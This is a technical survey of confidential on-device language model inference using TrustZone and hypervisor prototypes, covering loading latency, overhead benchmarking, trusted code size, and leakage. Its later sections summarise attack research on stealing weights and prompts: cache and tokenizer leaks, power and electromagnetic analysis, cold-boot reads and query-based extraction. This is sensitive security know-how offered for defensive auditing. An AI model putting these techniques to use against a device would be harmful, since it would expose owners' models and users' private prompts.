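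The protected side can detect the swap if it keeps a record of the current version that the kernel can't roll back. Many flash chips have a small area for this, called a replay-protected memory block (RPMB). It uses a secret key to authenticate requests and a counter to distinguish new writes from old ones. The 8 GB model could stay in ordinary storage, with only its hash in the protected block. OP-TEE can protect its own files this way, but it has no rollback protection when this feature is off. NVIDIA's *Secure Storage* lists ordinary file storage as the default for its Jetson computers, so developers can't assume the protection is on.

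Revoking a model is harder, because a phone can keep using a model it already has even if the server sees outdated software in its certificate and refuses to send new ones. ASGARD's sealed copy works without contacting the provider. The provider could make the key expire unless the phone renews it, but the protected side would then need a clock that the kernel can't set, and owners couldn't use the model during long periods offline. An expired key also wouldn't stop someone from using weights they had already extracted.

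### Where the 11.6 seconds go

The simplest way to load a model is to finish each step before starting the next. Wang and colleagues found that this added 11.6 seconds to the time to first token for Llama-3-8B:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting the program, reading the model's description and preparing the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Allocating 8 GB of contiguous memory, with many pages to move | Up to 4.2 s |
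| Reading the weights from flash | About 4.2 s |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 s |

Decryption is the shortest step and the only one that exists purely for secrecy. An unprotected model would also have to start up and read its weights, although it wouldn't need contiguous memory.

TZ-LLM removes most of the 2.3 seconds by saving a snapshot of the program's state after its first start-up. It stores the snapshot encrypted on flash and restores it for each request. The snapshot needs the same protection against forgery as the weights, because someone who could change it could change how the program behaves.

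### Loading while computing

The remaining steps can overlap because they use different hardware. The flash chip can read one layer's weights while the processor decrypts another's and the NPU computes with a third's. Because an ordinary language model's operations always run in the same order, TZ-LLM can work out in advance which weights to load next. Before each operation, it adds three loading tasks that allocate memory, read the weights and decrypt them.

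The flash chip and the NPU simply take their tasks in the model's order. The processor is harder to schedule because it has to allocate memory, decrypt weights and perform the operations that don't run on the NPU, such as attention. TZ-LLM uses the following rule:

1. If one of the model's own operations is ready for the processor, run it.
2. Otherwise, run the allocation or decryption task that belongs to the earliest unfinished operation.

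Suppose the processor could run attention for layer 5, decrypt weights for layer 7 or allocate memory for layer 9. It runs attention first, because the NPU may be waiting for the result. It then decrypts the weights for layer 7, because layer 7 runs before layer 9.

A long allocation could still delay an urgent operation that became ready a moment later. TZ-LLM therefore divides allocation and decryption into small pieces and checks for more urgent work after each one. Overlapping the steps cut the time to first token by up to 31.7%, and interrupting long tasks cut it by up to a further 16.2%.

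### The shortest possible wait

No schedule can finish before its busiest part does. With all times measured from start to finish, the lower bound on TTFT is

**TTFT ≥ max(F, A + D + P, P + N)**

where F is the time to read from flash, A to allocate memory and D to decrypt. P and N are the times for the model's own operations on the processor and the NPU. The second total covers everything the processor has to do. The third adds the processor's and NPU's computing times because each operation usually needs the previous one's result, so the two can't work at the same time on one prompt.

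Wu and colleagues' published times for Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token prompt show how much time overlapping the steps can save. Reading took 3.27 seconds, decryption 1.32 and computation 2.83. They don't report how the computation time was split between the processor and the NPU, so the 1 second used here for the processor's share is an assumption.

| | Contiguous allocation | FlexServe's page-by-page allocation |
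|---|---|---|
| Flash reading (F) | 3.27 s | 3.27 s |
| Processor work (A + D + P) | 6.44 + 1.32 + 1.00 = 8.76 s | 0.57 + 1.32 + 1.00 = 2.89 s |
| Computation (P + N) | 2.83 s | 2.83 s |
| Lower bound | 8.76 s | 3.27 s |
| One step after another (A + F + D + P + N) | 13.86 s | 7.99 s |

Overlapping could save at most 37% of the wait with contiguous allocation and 59% with page-by-page allocation. The assumed 1-second share makes little difference, because processor work takes the longest in the first column whatever the share, and flash reading takes the longest in the second unless the share exceeds about 1.4 seconds.

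Longer prompts hide more of the loading time. On Wang and colleagues' board, computation for a 512-token prompt takes about 13 seconds, while allocation, reading and decryption together take about 9 seconds. With very short prompts, they found that reading from flash was the bottleneck. This is consistent with their faster, four-threaded allocation, which takes less time than reading.

On a board with heavy memory use, TZ-LLM's time to first token was 0.01% to 9.9% above the bound. Without that memory load, it was up to 10.4% above. These tests started with 20% of the weights already in memory, because otherwise every schedule has to wait for the first weights to arrive. They therefore show that a better scheduling rule would gain little, but not that a completely cold start comes within 10% of the bound.

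### Keeping part of the model in memory

TZ-LLM can avoid the initial wait by keeping the earliest layers in secure memory after an answer and loading the rest while it processes the next request. Wang and colleagues found that the time to first token fell roughly in proportion to the amount kept, until the rest could load without delaying computation. Keeping more than that brought little benefit.

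That point can be roughly estimated from the table above. With page-by-page allocation, keeping about 14% of the weights (1.1 GB) in memory would reduce flash reading to the 2.83 seconds needed for computation. With contiguous allocation, the phone would have to keep about 76% (6 GB) to reduce the processor's work to the same time. Faster allocation therefore also reduces the memory needed between requests.

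Keeping the whole model in memory slows other apps. When Wu and colleagues permanently reserved 8 GB for it, a PostgreSQL database on the same board dropped from 1,546 to 883 transactions a second. Releasing all the model's memory after each answer made the time to first token 2.54 times as long.

FlexServe divides the available memory among several models according to how often apps have recently used them. A model that usually receives long prompts gets less, because more of its loading can overlap with computation. FlexServe also detects repeated sequences of models, such as one that reads a screen followed by one that plans an action, and loads the next model while the current one is still producing its answer. Caching shortened the time to first token by an average of 37% beyond FlexServe's other improvements. Some of that gain may come from saved KV caches, which let a model avoid reprocessing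 earlier parts of a conversation.

### Decrypting on the way from storage

Decryption can slow the model even when it isn't the longest step, because it competes with computation for the processor and memory. In Wu and colleagues' test, decrypting at the same time lengthened computation from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds.

Some phone chips, including ones from Qualcomm and Google, have a circuit that decrypts data as it travels from storage to memory. FlexServe's design would reserve this circuit for the protected side while loading a model, just as it reserves the NPU. Wu and colleagues' board doesn't have one, so they emulated its effect and estimated a further 16% reduction in the time to first token.

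The circuit would also change the order of the security steps. TZ-LLM can load the weights into unprotected memory because they are still encrypted when they arrive. With inline decryption, they would arrive readable, so the hypervisor would have to hide the memory pages before loading began. The program would still need to check for forged data, and doing this on the processor would cancel some of the saving.

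### Models that choose their own path

The pipeline works less well for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network selects a few for each token. The selection isn't known in advance, so TZ-LLM loads every expert. Wang and colleagues report the same problem for models that can stop before their last layer. They note that later requests may use weights that the first request didn't need.

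The waste is probably greatest for short prompts, because the tokens of a long prompt are likely to select most of the experts between them. Wu and colleagues suggest managing memory separately for each expert, but they haven't built this. Loading only the selected experts would save time but create a new leak, because the untrusted operating system handles every read from flash and could see which experts a user's prompt had selected.

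## Measuring what the protection costs

How slow a protected language model appears depends on what it is compared with. On Wang and colleagues' board, a naive protected version of Llama-3-8B took 11.6 seconds to load and 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt on the main processor, about 176 seconds in total. An unprotected version that used the NPU and already had all its weights in memory took about 13 seconds. Across four models, TZ-LLM took 13% to 19% longer than unprotected versions of this kind, which for Llama-3-8B means roughly 15 to 16 seconds in total. This is about 91% less time than the naive version took.

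### Judging a claim of low overhead

Comparing a design with a naive protected version shows how much its techniques help. A company that already ships an unprotected model has more use for a comparison with an unprotected version, which shows the overhead of keeping the model secret. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser complains that he often finds highly misleading benchmarks in systems papers, and he thinks incompetence is as likely a cause as intent.

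Even an honest choice of baseline can change the measured overhead a lot. For one AgenTEE chatbot, Abdollahi and colleagues found an overhead of 5.1% compared with ordinary processes but only 2.0% compared with ordinary virtual machines. If they had timed only the model's own computation, the first figure would have been 6.6%.

The measured overhead also depends on whether the unprotected version already has its weights in memory. If it does, the overhead includes the time the protected version takes to reload the model, which an unprotected app would also need if it released its memory between requests. Prompt length and memory pressure affect how much of that loading the protected version can overlap with computation.

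FlexServe slowed ordinary programs by 2.46% on average, but some may have slowed down much more. The average comes from the SPEC CPU tests, and *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a survey of systems security papers, found that a system's overhead on those tests often differs at least tenfold between the best and worst programs.

The three main prototypes differ on nearly all these points:

| | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
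|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Orange Pi 5 Plus, 16 GB | NanoPC-T6, 16 GB | Board with an RK3588S chip |
| Models | Four language models, 1 to 8 GB | Language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Six networks, the largest needing about 55 MB |
| Unprotected baseline | Weights in memory, and weights read from flash | Weights loaded while computing | Same network in the ordinary operating system |
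| Input | 32 to 512 tokens, and three sets of realistic prompts | Several prompt lengths, and agent tasks | One small picture or 16 tokens |
| Memory used by other programs | 6 to 13 GB | Usually 8 GB | Guest has its own 512 MB |

### TZ-LLM's results

Wang and colleagues used three collections of realistic prompts for conversation, chat summaries and app control. TZ-LLM's average time to first token was 76.1% to 90.9% shorter than the naive version's, depending on the model and the collection. Most of that gain came from the NPU. In the Llama-3-8B example, adding just an NPU to the naive version would cut the wait from 176 seconds to about 25.

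TZ-LLM was 5.2% to 28.3% slower than an unprotected version that also read its weights from flash. This comparison better measures the slowdown caused by secrecy, because both versions used the same method of loading weights while computing. The unprotected version differed only in skipping decryption and allocating ordinary memory instead of a contiguous block.

TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long as a version with its weights already in memory, and 2.5 to 3.7 times as long on the short conversation prompts. Most of this extra time comes from giving the memory back to other apps between requests, not from secrecy. With 32-token prompts, TZ-LLM was only 2.5% to 22.3% slower than an unprotected version that read its weights from flash, so that version must also have been far slower than the one with weights in memory. On the summary and app-control prompts, TZ-LLM took 8.1% to 21.2% longer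 than the in-memory version.

Decoding was 1.3% to 4.9% slower than without protection. All the weights are in memory by the time decoding starts, and the remaining overhead comes from communication between the two NPU drivers. Larger models slowed down less because each NPU job takes longer, while the communication takes about the same time. Decoding was 0.9% to 23.2% faster than in the naive version, since the NPU helps little when processing one token at a time.

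### Why medium prompts suffer most

Compared with the unprotected version that read from flash, TZ-LLM was 22.2% to 55.3% slower at 128 tokens but only 10.2% to 15.2% slower at 512. The overhead rises and then falls with prompt length because reading, processor work and computation overlap, so the longest of the three determines the time to first token. Protection mainly adds processor work, which delays the first token only when it takes longer than the other two.

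In an example with invented numbers, reading the weights takes 4 seconds, and allocation and decryption add 3 seconds of processor work. Computation time grows in proportion to the prompt's length and is split equally between the processor and the NPU.

| | 32 tokens | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading from flash | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Computation, processor and NPU together | 1 s | 4 s | 16 s |
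| Processor work with protection | 3.5 s | 5 s | 11 s |
| Wait without protection | 4 s | 4 s | 16 s |
| Wait with protection | 4 s | 5 s | 16 s |
| Slowdown | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The processor can finish its extra work while the flash chip is reading if the prompt is short, or while the NPU is computing if it is long. At 128 tokens, neither the reading nor the computation lasts long enough to hide all of the extra work. In practice, some slowdown always remains because the tasks never overlap perfectly and they compete for the processor and memory.

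TZ-LLM's good result at 512 tokens depends on the computation taking long enough to hide the loading. A phone with a much faster NPU would have a shorter wait, but the computation would hide less of the loading, so the percentage overhead could rise unless storage and the processor also became faster.

### FlexServe's two protected baselines

Wu and colleagues report that FlexServe produced its first token 10.05 times as fast, on average, as a naive protected version that used only the main processor and had to clear contiguous memory. FlexServe was 2.44 times as fast as an improved baseline they built with the NPU and overlapped loading.

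Both headline figures match the plain average of results from three different experiments:

| Experiment | Speed compared with naive version | Speed compared with improved version |
|---|---|---|
| One model, nothing kept in memory | 7.15 times | 1.85 times |
| Several models, with a 4 GB cache | 8.84 times | 2.53 times |
| Ten agent tasks using several models | 14.15 times | 2.94 times |
| Average of the three | 10.05 times | 2.44 times |

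The measurements for the agent tasks included the full answers of every model before the last one, as well as the time to first token. Wu and colleagues describe the 2.53 in the text as a maximum, not an average, so the 2.44 may be slightly too high. For someone who uses one model occasionally, the figures without a cache are more relevant.

Wu and colleagues discuss TZ-LLM but don't measure it. Like TZ-LLM, their improved baseline combines contiguous memory, the NPU and overlapped loading, but it allocates memory only about a third as fast as TZ-LLM can with four threads.

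The earlier bounds for Llama-3.1-8B with a 128-token prompt give a rough idea of how much this matters. They were 8.76 seconds with the slow contiguous allocation and 3.27 seconds for FlexServe, a ratio of 2.7. With TZ-LLM's faster allocation, which takes about 2.1 seconds, the first bound falls to about 4.4 seconds and the ratio to about 1.4. This estimate combines measurements from two boards and assumes perfect overlap, but it suggests that FlexServe's lead over TZ-LLM would be much smaller than its lead over the improved baseline.

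FlexServe's lead also depends on other programs occupying memory. Without them, FlexServe and the improved baseline took about the same time. Across background loads from 0 to 10 GB, FlexServe was 1.87 times as fast on average and 3.05 times as fast at most.

Decoding in FlexServe was 3.01% slower on average than without protection, and 6.29% slower at worst. It is harder to determine how much protection delays the first token. For Llama-3.1-8B and a 128-token prompt, Wu and colleagues report 1.94 seconds for computation in an unprotected system and 2.83 seconds for FlexServe's prefill step, which is 46% longer. Protection adds very little time to launching a job, so a likelier explanation is that FlexServe replaces the manufacturer's NPU library with reverse-engineered routines. A company using the design as it stands would still have the slower prefill. When the model has to load from storage,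 reading it takes 3.27 seconds, which could hide much of the difference.

### ASGARD's small models

Moon and colleagues measured much shorter jobs. Protection added 1.39% to the running time of MobileNetV1 and 2.62% to that of InceptionV3, both image classifiers. Grouping operations, as described earlier, cut the overhead of the worst case, Lite Transformer's decoder, from 33.9% to 3.3%. The largest overhead among the six networks was then 6.1%. Each decoder run lasts less than 3 milliseconds, so even the 33.9% overhead added less than a millisecond, which a user would not notice in a single run. The delay would add up in an app that ran the decoder for hundreds of tokens in a row.

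The researchers fixed the speeds of the processor, memory and NPU, turned off the four slower processor cores, and tied the virtual machine to one core. These settings make small differences easier to measure, but a phone in normal use constantly changes its clock speeds and moves work between cores.

The tests don't show how ASGARD would perform with a large language model. The decoder produced only one token from a 16-token input, and the timings don't include loading gigabytes of weights while other apps compete for memory. ASGARD's overhead of a few percent therefore isn't comparable to TZ-LLM's 5.2% to 28.3%, which includes loading.

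### Counting the code to trust

Protection also adds code that the model's owner has to trust. The three teams count their code differently, and Moon and colleagues give the size of ASGARD's guest in megabytes rather than lines of code.

| Trusted part | TZ-LLM | FlexServe | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monitor (EL3) | No additions reported | Shares 4,500 new lines with the hypervisor | Unchanged |
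| Hypervisor (EL2) | None | Shares 4,500 new lines with the monitor | About 2,200 lines added to 12,000 |
| Protected operating system | 112 lines added to 17,000 | OP-TEE, with no count of changes | Linux kernel of 7.9 MB |
| Inference program | *llama.cpp*, with 1,200 lines added | 8,300 lines | 5.6 MB, including the closed NPU library |
| Driver for secret NPU jobs | About 1,000 new lines | Ordinary driver, moved into a sandbox | Ordinary driver, 0.28 MB of the kernel |
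| Complete guest image | None | None | 17.4 MB |

TZ-LLM adds the smallest amount of privileged code, and its driver is small enough for one person to review. But the new code is only a small part of what the owner must trust, because the inference program also includes the rest of *llama.cpp* and OpenSSL, a large encryption library used to decrypt the weights. FlexServe's purpose-built inference program might be easier to review as a whole, although it supports fewer models.

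FlexServe's count leaves out the sandboxed NPU driver. A company that relies on correct answers should probably include it, given the tampering risk described earlier.

Closed software is harder to assess than open software of the same size. Outsiders can test the NPU library in ASGARD's guest but can't read its source code. These counts also exclude the manufacturer's existing secure monitor and the NPU itself, although all three designs depend on both.

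A larger program can even be safer than a smaller one. Control-flow integrity, a set of checks that makes it harder for an attacker to redirect a program, accounts for 3.3 MB of ASGARD's guest kernel. Moon and colleagues sensibly kept it, since removing it would make the kernel 41% smaller but easier to attack.

A flaw in ASGARD's hypervisor would do more damage than one in its guest, so the location of the code matters too. Moon and colleagues kept their additions to the hypervisor small by leaving the IOMMU's power and clock management in the ordinary kernel. Moving it into the hypervisor would have added about 13,000 lines, more than the original hypervisor contained. This is safe on their chip because the NPU loses power whenever its IOMMU does. If an NPU on another chip could keep running without its IOMMU, the hypervisor might need much of that extra code.

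The future code size is just as uncertain for realms. The CAEC paper reports 29,000 lines in the Realm Management Monitor, about 2,000 more than the AgenTEE paper reports, although both projects used version 0.5.0. CAEC's memory sharing adds 1,825 lines, and support for an NPU will probably add more.

### One chip family and no shared test

TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD all ran on development boards with Rockchip chips from the RK3588 family. The speed tests for AgenTEE and Devlore, the main prototypes for Arm's newer architecture, also used RK3588 boards. A design that works well on the RK3588's NPU may do worse on one that launches jobs differently, resets slowly or keeps more data inside.

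The boards also differ from phones in ways that affect loading. Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues read their models from solid-state drives at 2 GB a second or more. A phone with slower storage would take longer to load the weights, but more of the decryption would overlap with the reading. The percentage overhead could therefore fall even though the user waited longer.

Both teams filled the memory with other programs but kept those programs from competing much for the processor. Wang and colleagues ran them on separate cores, and Wu and colleagues chose a load that used little processor time or memory bandwidth. On a phone that is also running a game or a video call, allocation and decryption would compete for the processor, and the protection would probably slow the model more. These speed results don't cover battery use or heat, which can force a phone to slow down during a long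 answer.

No independent group appears to have run the three systems on the same workload. Each team built its own baselines, so even the naive baselines differ. The comparison also omits other designs, such as SmartZone, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe as another way to run language models in TrustZone.

Comparing TZ-LLM and FlexServe directly looks feasible, since both have run an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a 16 GB board with closely related chips. The test should use the same weights, storage and NPU routines for both, and include an unprotected version that also loads from flash. Testers should report waiting times in seconds for short, medium and long prompts, first with memory nearly empty and then with it nearly full. Including ASGARD would require a larger guest and support for a language model.

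## What still leaks and how to test for it

A protected model can leak information even when its barriers work. The operating system supplies the model's memory and schedules its jobs, so part of the model's activity is visible to it. A nearby probe can pick up signals from the chip. The trusted code may have flaws, and anyone who can use the model can collect its answers.

### What the operating system learns by managing the hardware

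In TZ-LLM, the operating system learns the sizes of the weight matrices when the protected side requests memory for them. It can also time each secret NPU job, because it hands over the NPU and later gets it back. Wang and colleagues say that these observations may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights.

Suppose the operating system didn't know that a phone was running Llama-3-8B. At one byte per weight, each layer of that model has two matrices of 16.8 MB, two of 4.2 MB and three of 58.7 MB. If the operating system saw this pattern of requests 32 times, it would know that the model had 32 layers. It could also work out that each layer was 4,096 values wide, because 16.8 million is 4,096 squared.

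Every model fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B would produce the same pattern, because fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but not the size of the matrices or the number of multiplications. *CloakLM* (2026), which concerns graphics processors in servers, similarly describes one group of timing attacks as limited to coarse properties such as model size or architecture. The pattern would still identify Llama-3-8B as the base model, which would help someone train a copy from the hidden model's answers.

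Moon and colleagues note that the host in ASGARD could also measure the time between two NPU interrupts and perhaps infer which operations ran in between. They group operations for speed, which also gives the host fewer interrupts to time.

The operating system can also learn something about the user from memory requests. Qwen3-8B's KV cache takes a gigabyte for 7,000 tokens, or about 36 memory pages per token. If the protected side requested those pages only as it needed them, the kernel could estimate the length of a conversation almost to the token.

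Wang and colleagues suggest hiding the structure with dummy loading and dummy computation, but they didn't measure the overhead. By a rough estimate, it would be large for Llama-3-8B. Padding all seven matrices in a layer to the size of the largest would increase their total from 218 MB to 411 MB. Over 32 layers, this would add about 6.2 GB of memory and, at 2 GB a second, about 3 seconds of reading. If job times are proportional to matrix size, making every NPU job last as long as the longest would nearly double the total NPU time.

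Requesting memory in equal blocks of 64 MB would waste much less memory, less than one block, but it would not hide the model's approximate total size or its job times. A company whose model has a public architecture has little reason to use either measure.

### When memory accesses reveal values

Timing and memory requests leak information about the weights unless the software does the same work whatever the weights' values are. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on neural network libraries whose work did vary with the weights. The libraries ran in an enclave, the protected environment of Intel's SGX. The untrusted operating system handles an enclave's page faults, the exceptions that occur when software uses a memory page that isn't available, so it can make a page unavailable and learn whether the enclave tries to use it. It can also interrupt the enclave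 after every instruction.

Activation functions are the short non-linear steps between a network's layers. If the code for one takes different paths for small and large numbers, an attacker can tell which path it took from the pages it uses. Each observation gives only a rough comparison, but many comparisons with different inputs can narrow down a weight. The SGX attack shows that control over interrupts can be used to extract model weights, at least on Intel's hardware, although Moon and colleagues wrote in the ASGARD paper that no existing work had done so.

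The phone designs give the untrusted operating system less control over page tables. In TZ-LLM and FlexServe, the secure operating system maps the model's memory, so the ordinary kernel can't make a page unavailable and watch for the fault. ASGARD's host can take a page back, but the hypervisor wipes it first, so a single observation would damage the model. In both TZ-LLM and ASGARD, the untrusted operating system still decides when protected threads run and may be able to interrupt them at revealing moments.

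Caches can also leak information, because protected software often shares them with ordinary apps. An app that times access to its own data can tell which parts of the cache other software has just used. Prompts are probably more exposed to this than weights, because the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, looks up pieces of the prompt in a table. *OTRO* (2026) reports that someone who can see which entries the tokenizer reads can reconstruct the prompt exactly, even if the model runs in a protected environment. That work concerns cloud servers, but *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes an attack on local models that interpret images. In that attack, a program without administrator rights infers an image's dimensions from timing and the kind of content it shows from cache activity.

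The remedy is code whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. This should be practical for short activation functions. *OTRO* found that simple versions of tokenizers written this way were too slow for serving language models.

### Power and electromagnetic signals

Switching a bit in a chip takes a little energy, so power use and electromagnetic emissions depend slightly on the data. Correlation power analysis exploits this to recover a model's weights. For each possible value of a weight (only 256 for an 8-bit weight), the analyst predicts how many bits would switch for each of a series of known inputs, then compares the predictions with recordings of the power use or emissions. The correct value should match best.

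In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the matrix-multiplication units of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. The weights were 8-bit integers, as in many phone models. The researchers chose the inputs, placed a probe over the exposed chip and needed on the order of 100,000 recordings. In exploratory tests with a small Llama model on a desktop graphics card, they also detected leakage a metre away through glass, but detecting that a signal depends on the weights is much easier than recovering them.

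Recovering a whole model is harder still. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated recordings without any noise. An eight-layer network needed 5,000 recordings and an 11-layer one needed 20,000, but 200,000 weren't enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract. Data becomes less varied as it passes through a network, which makes possible weights harder to tell apart in the later layers.

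Realistic noise made the attack fail much earlier. Qaiss and colleagues simulated 12.24 million recordings of a trained image network, using a noise level estimated from a previous physical attack. They recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly and 1.74% of the second layer's.

This is good news for a company that ships a large model, but models on phones may still be vulnerable. Qaiss and colleagues studied 16-bit floating-point models and say that integer models may be easier to attack. An attacker also may not need to recover every layer. The researchers found that keeping the layers they had recovered reduced the training data needed to build an equivalent model. Horvath and colleagues add that a company using LoRA changes only a small set of weights, so a thief who already has the public model needs to steal only those.

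A model's architecture leaks more easily than its weights. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (2025) reports recovering the hardware settings of an accelerator on a reprogrammable chip with more than 95% accuracy, in an attack phase that lasted 337 milliseconds.

Text may also leak sooner than weights. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama-3.2-1B on its main processor. They used *llama.cpp*, the same inference program as TZ-LLM, and the Pi's processor cores are the same type as the faster cores on TZ-LLM's board. They identified, with 97.2% accuracy, which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. For words absent from their training recordings, their top 100 guesses from about 128,000 candidates included the correct token 67% of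 the time. They also recovered the general meaning of prompts.

The conditions favoured the attack because the main dataset had 120,750 recordings, all made with the same prompt apart from the sensitive word. Hiding the weights would make it harder to recognise unfamiliar words, because the method for doing so used the model's internal states and its public vocabulary matrix. But to recognise words from a fixed list, an attacker needs only labelled recordings, which they could collect on their own phone.

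Alhalawani and colleagues also fixed the processor at 1.5 GHz, which gave them a longer and more stable signal to record. An untrusted operating system that controls the clock could do the same. Moon and colleagues suggest that a hostile host might similarly slow the NPU in ASGARD to amplify an existing side channel, but they leave this to future work. A manufacturer worried about physical attackers could have trusted firmware set a minimum clock speed. This would limit how far an attacker could slow the processor, but it would not stop the emissions.

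### Reading the memory chips

TrustZone leaves memory unencrypted, so someone with physical access to the phone can read the weights from the memory chips, for example with a cold-boot attack. This attack works because memory loses its contents only gradually after the power goes off. *Deep-Freeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) used one to recover a model from a commercial device, as cited in *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on side-channel protection for Google's small Edge TPU accelerators.

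The memory encryption in Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture should stop this, but the chip would still decrypt the weights for computation, and the accelerator's power and electromagnetic signals could leak information about them. Encrypting memory also doesn't by itself hide which addresses the chip reads. Moon and colleagues cite an attack by Hua, Zhang and Suh that used memory access patterns to find the ratio between a model's weights and its biases.

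Encryption wouldn't stop software that has permission to read the memory, because the hardware automatically decrypts the data for it. A flaw in a realm's own software could still expose the model. Encryption alone also doesn't guarantee that the hardware detects altered or outdated data in memory, so a company should ask whether it does.

### Flaws in the trusted code

The barriers fail if an attacker can take over the code that controls them. In a 2020 survey that Moon and colleagues cite, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues found critical vulnerabilities in TrustZone systems from several major suppliers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on on-device AI and concluded that isolation makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways around it. Protected hypervisors have been on phones for a much shorter time than TrustZone, so fewer known flaws would be weak evidence that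 they are safer.

TZ-LLM, FlexServe and ASGARD are research prototypes and have no patch history, but their designs affect who could fix a flaw. In ASGARD, the model's provider signs the guest image, so the provider could fix a bug there without waiting for the phone's manufacturer. Fixing a bug in the hypervisor would require a new kernel image from the manufacturer. In FlexServe, the manufacturer also signs the inference program, so the model's owner would have to wait for the manufacturer even for a fix to that program.

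A phone's owner can refuse to install a patch and then attack the old version, so releasing a patch doesn't protect the AI model from them. Before choosing a phone, a company should ask the manufacturer how long past fixes to the secure world and hypervisor took to reach that phone's users. An average over all the manufacturer's phones could obscure the fact that one rarely gets updates.

### Copying a model through its answers

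A thief can train a copy on a hidden model's answers without breaking any barrier. The black-box copies described earlier were much less accurate than copies of unprotected models, but how well the attack works depends on the task and the number of queries.

A phone's owner could send far more queries than Zhang and colleagues allowed. An online service can limit how many requests each customer makes, but a model on a phone has no server to enforce a limit. The protected side could count requests, but the count would have to survive restarts and attempts to restore an older value. A strict limit would also annoy honest customers.

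Withholding confidence scores, as ASGARD does, makes each answer less useful to a thief. A label chosen from ten carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Ten 32-bit scores can carry more, though less than their full 320 bits because they depend on one another, and they show how close the model came to each alternative. A thief who sees only labels can still use them as training data and look for small changes to an input that alter the label.

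In principle, an attacker can recover a model's exact weights from its output labels alone. In 2025, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues published a method for doing this in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the network. Qaiss and colleagues point out that such methods need high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and work only on relatively small or simple networks. They are therefore not an immediate threat to a quantized language model on a phone. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026) have since combined the label-only approach with side channels, so a leak that looks harmless alone may still help an attacker steal the model.

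Withholding scores protects a language model less, because its answers have to contain text. At a maximum of 17 bits per token, a 500-token answer can carry 8,500 bits. Real text carries much less, but it is still a far more informative training example than a label. A thief who wants to imitate one narrow skill, such as summarising messages, may not need the original weights.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised kernel can still read an ordinary app's prompts and answers. A thief could use it to collect training data from real requests without sending any queries. Moving the app's sensitive code to the protected side would help, but the messages would also need a protected route from the keyboard and to the screen.

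### An audit list

A reviewer can test the barriers without access to a valuable model. The company can load a harmless test model whose weights contain a recognisable pattern, give the reviewer full control of the ordinary kernel, and have them search for the pattern wherever the kernel can read. The reviewer should also try the following:

| Part of the design | What to try | What a failure would show |
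|---|---|---|
| Memory requests | Offer blocks that are in the wrong place, already in use or part of other secure software | The kernel could read or overwrite part of the model |
| NPU jobs | Repeat queued jobs and run them out of order | The kernel could make the model compute with the wrong data |
| Thread scheduling | Wake threads early and interrupt them often | The kernel could make threads skip necessary waiting |
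| Model files and snapshots | Change bytes, swap layers and restore old versions | Forged data could reach trusted code, or an old flaw could return |
| Calls to the hypervisor or secure world | Use invalid device numbers and make conflicting calls at the same time | Two programs could control the NPU at once |
| Every device capable of DMA | Make it read and write a protected page, including after a restart or power change | One unguarded device could copy the whole model |
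| Switch to protected use | Start a long ordinary job, then request the switch | A leftover job could reach the model's memory |
| Switch to ordinary use | Use old address translations, and search the NPU's registers and internal memory | The next job could read what the model left behind |
| Release of memory | Search every returned page, including after a crash, a forced return or a shutdown of the protection | The kernel could read weights without breaking a barrier |

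The list of devices to test should come from the chip's full hardware description, because the ordinary operating system may not use every device that can read memory. Testing forced returns matters as much as testing normal ones, because a hostile kernel can interrupt the model at the worst moment.

Timing leaks need a statistical test. The reviewer can run two models with the same structure but different weights, and time the same NPU job many times in each. Alhalawani and colleagues checked their recordings for leakage with Welch's *t*-statistic, which would also work for job times:

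**t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)**

Here m is the mean time for each model, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates detectable leakage.

Suppose the mean times are 5.002 and 5.000 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds for both models. With 1,000 runs of each, t is about 2.2 and the design passes, but with 10,000 runs, t is about 7.1 and it fails. A pass means little unless the reviewer also reports the number of runs. The reviewer should run the two models in random order, so that a gradual change in the chip's temperature isn't mistaken for a difference between weights.

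A failed timing test would call for further investigation, because it would show that the weights affect how long the job takes, but it would not show that anyone could recover them. If the test pattern turns up in ordinary memory, the company should not ship the model until the manufacturer has fixed the fault. The reviewer should repeat the tests on the retail phone, because a development board may have different devices and start-up settings, and again after each firmware update.
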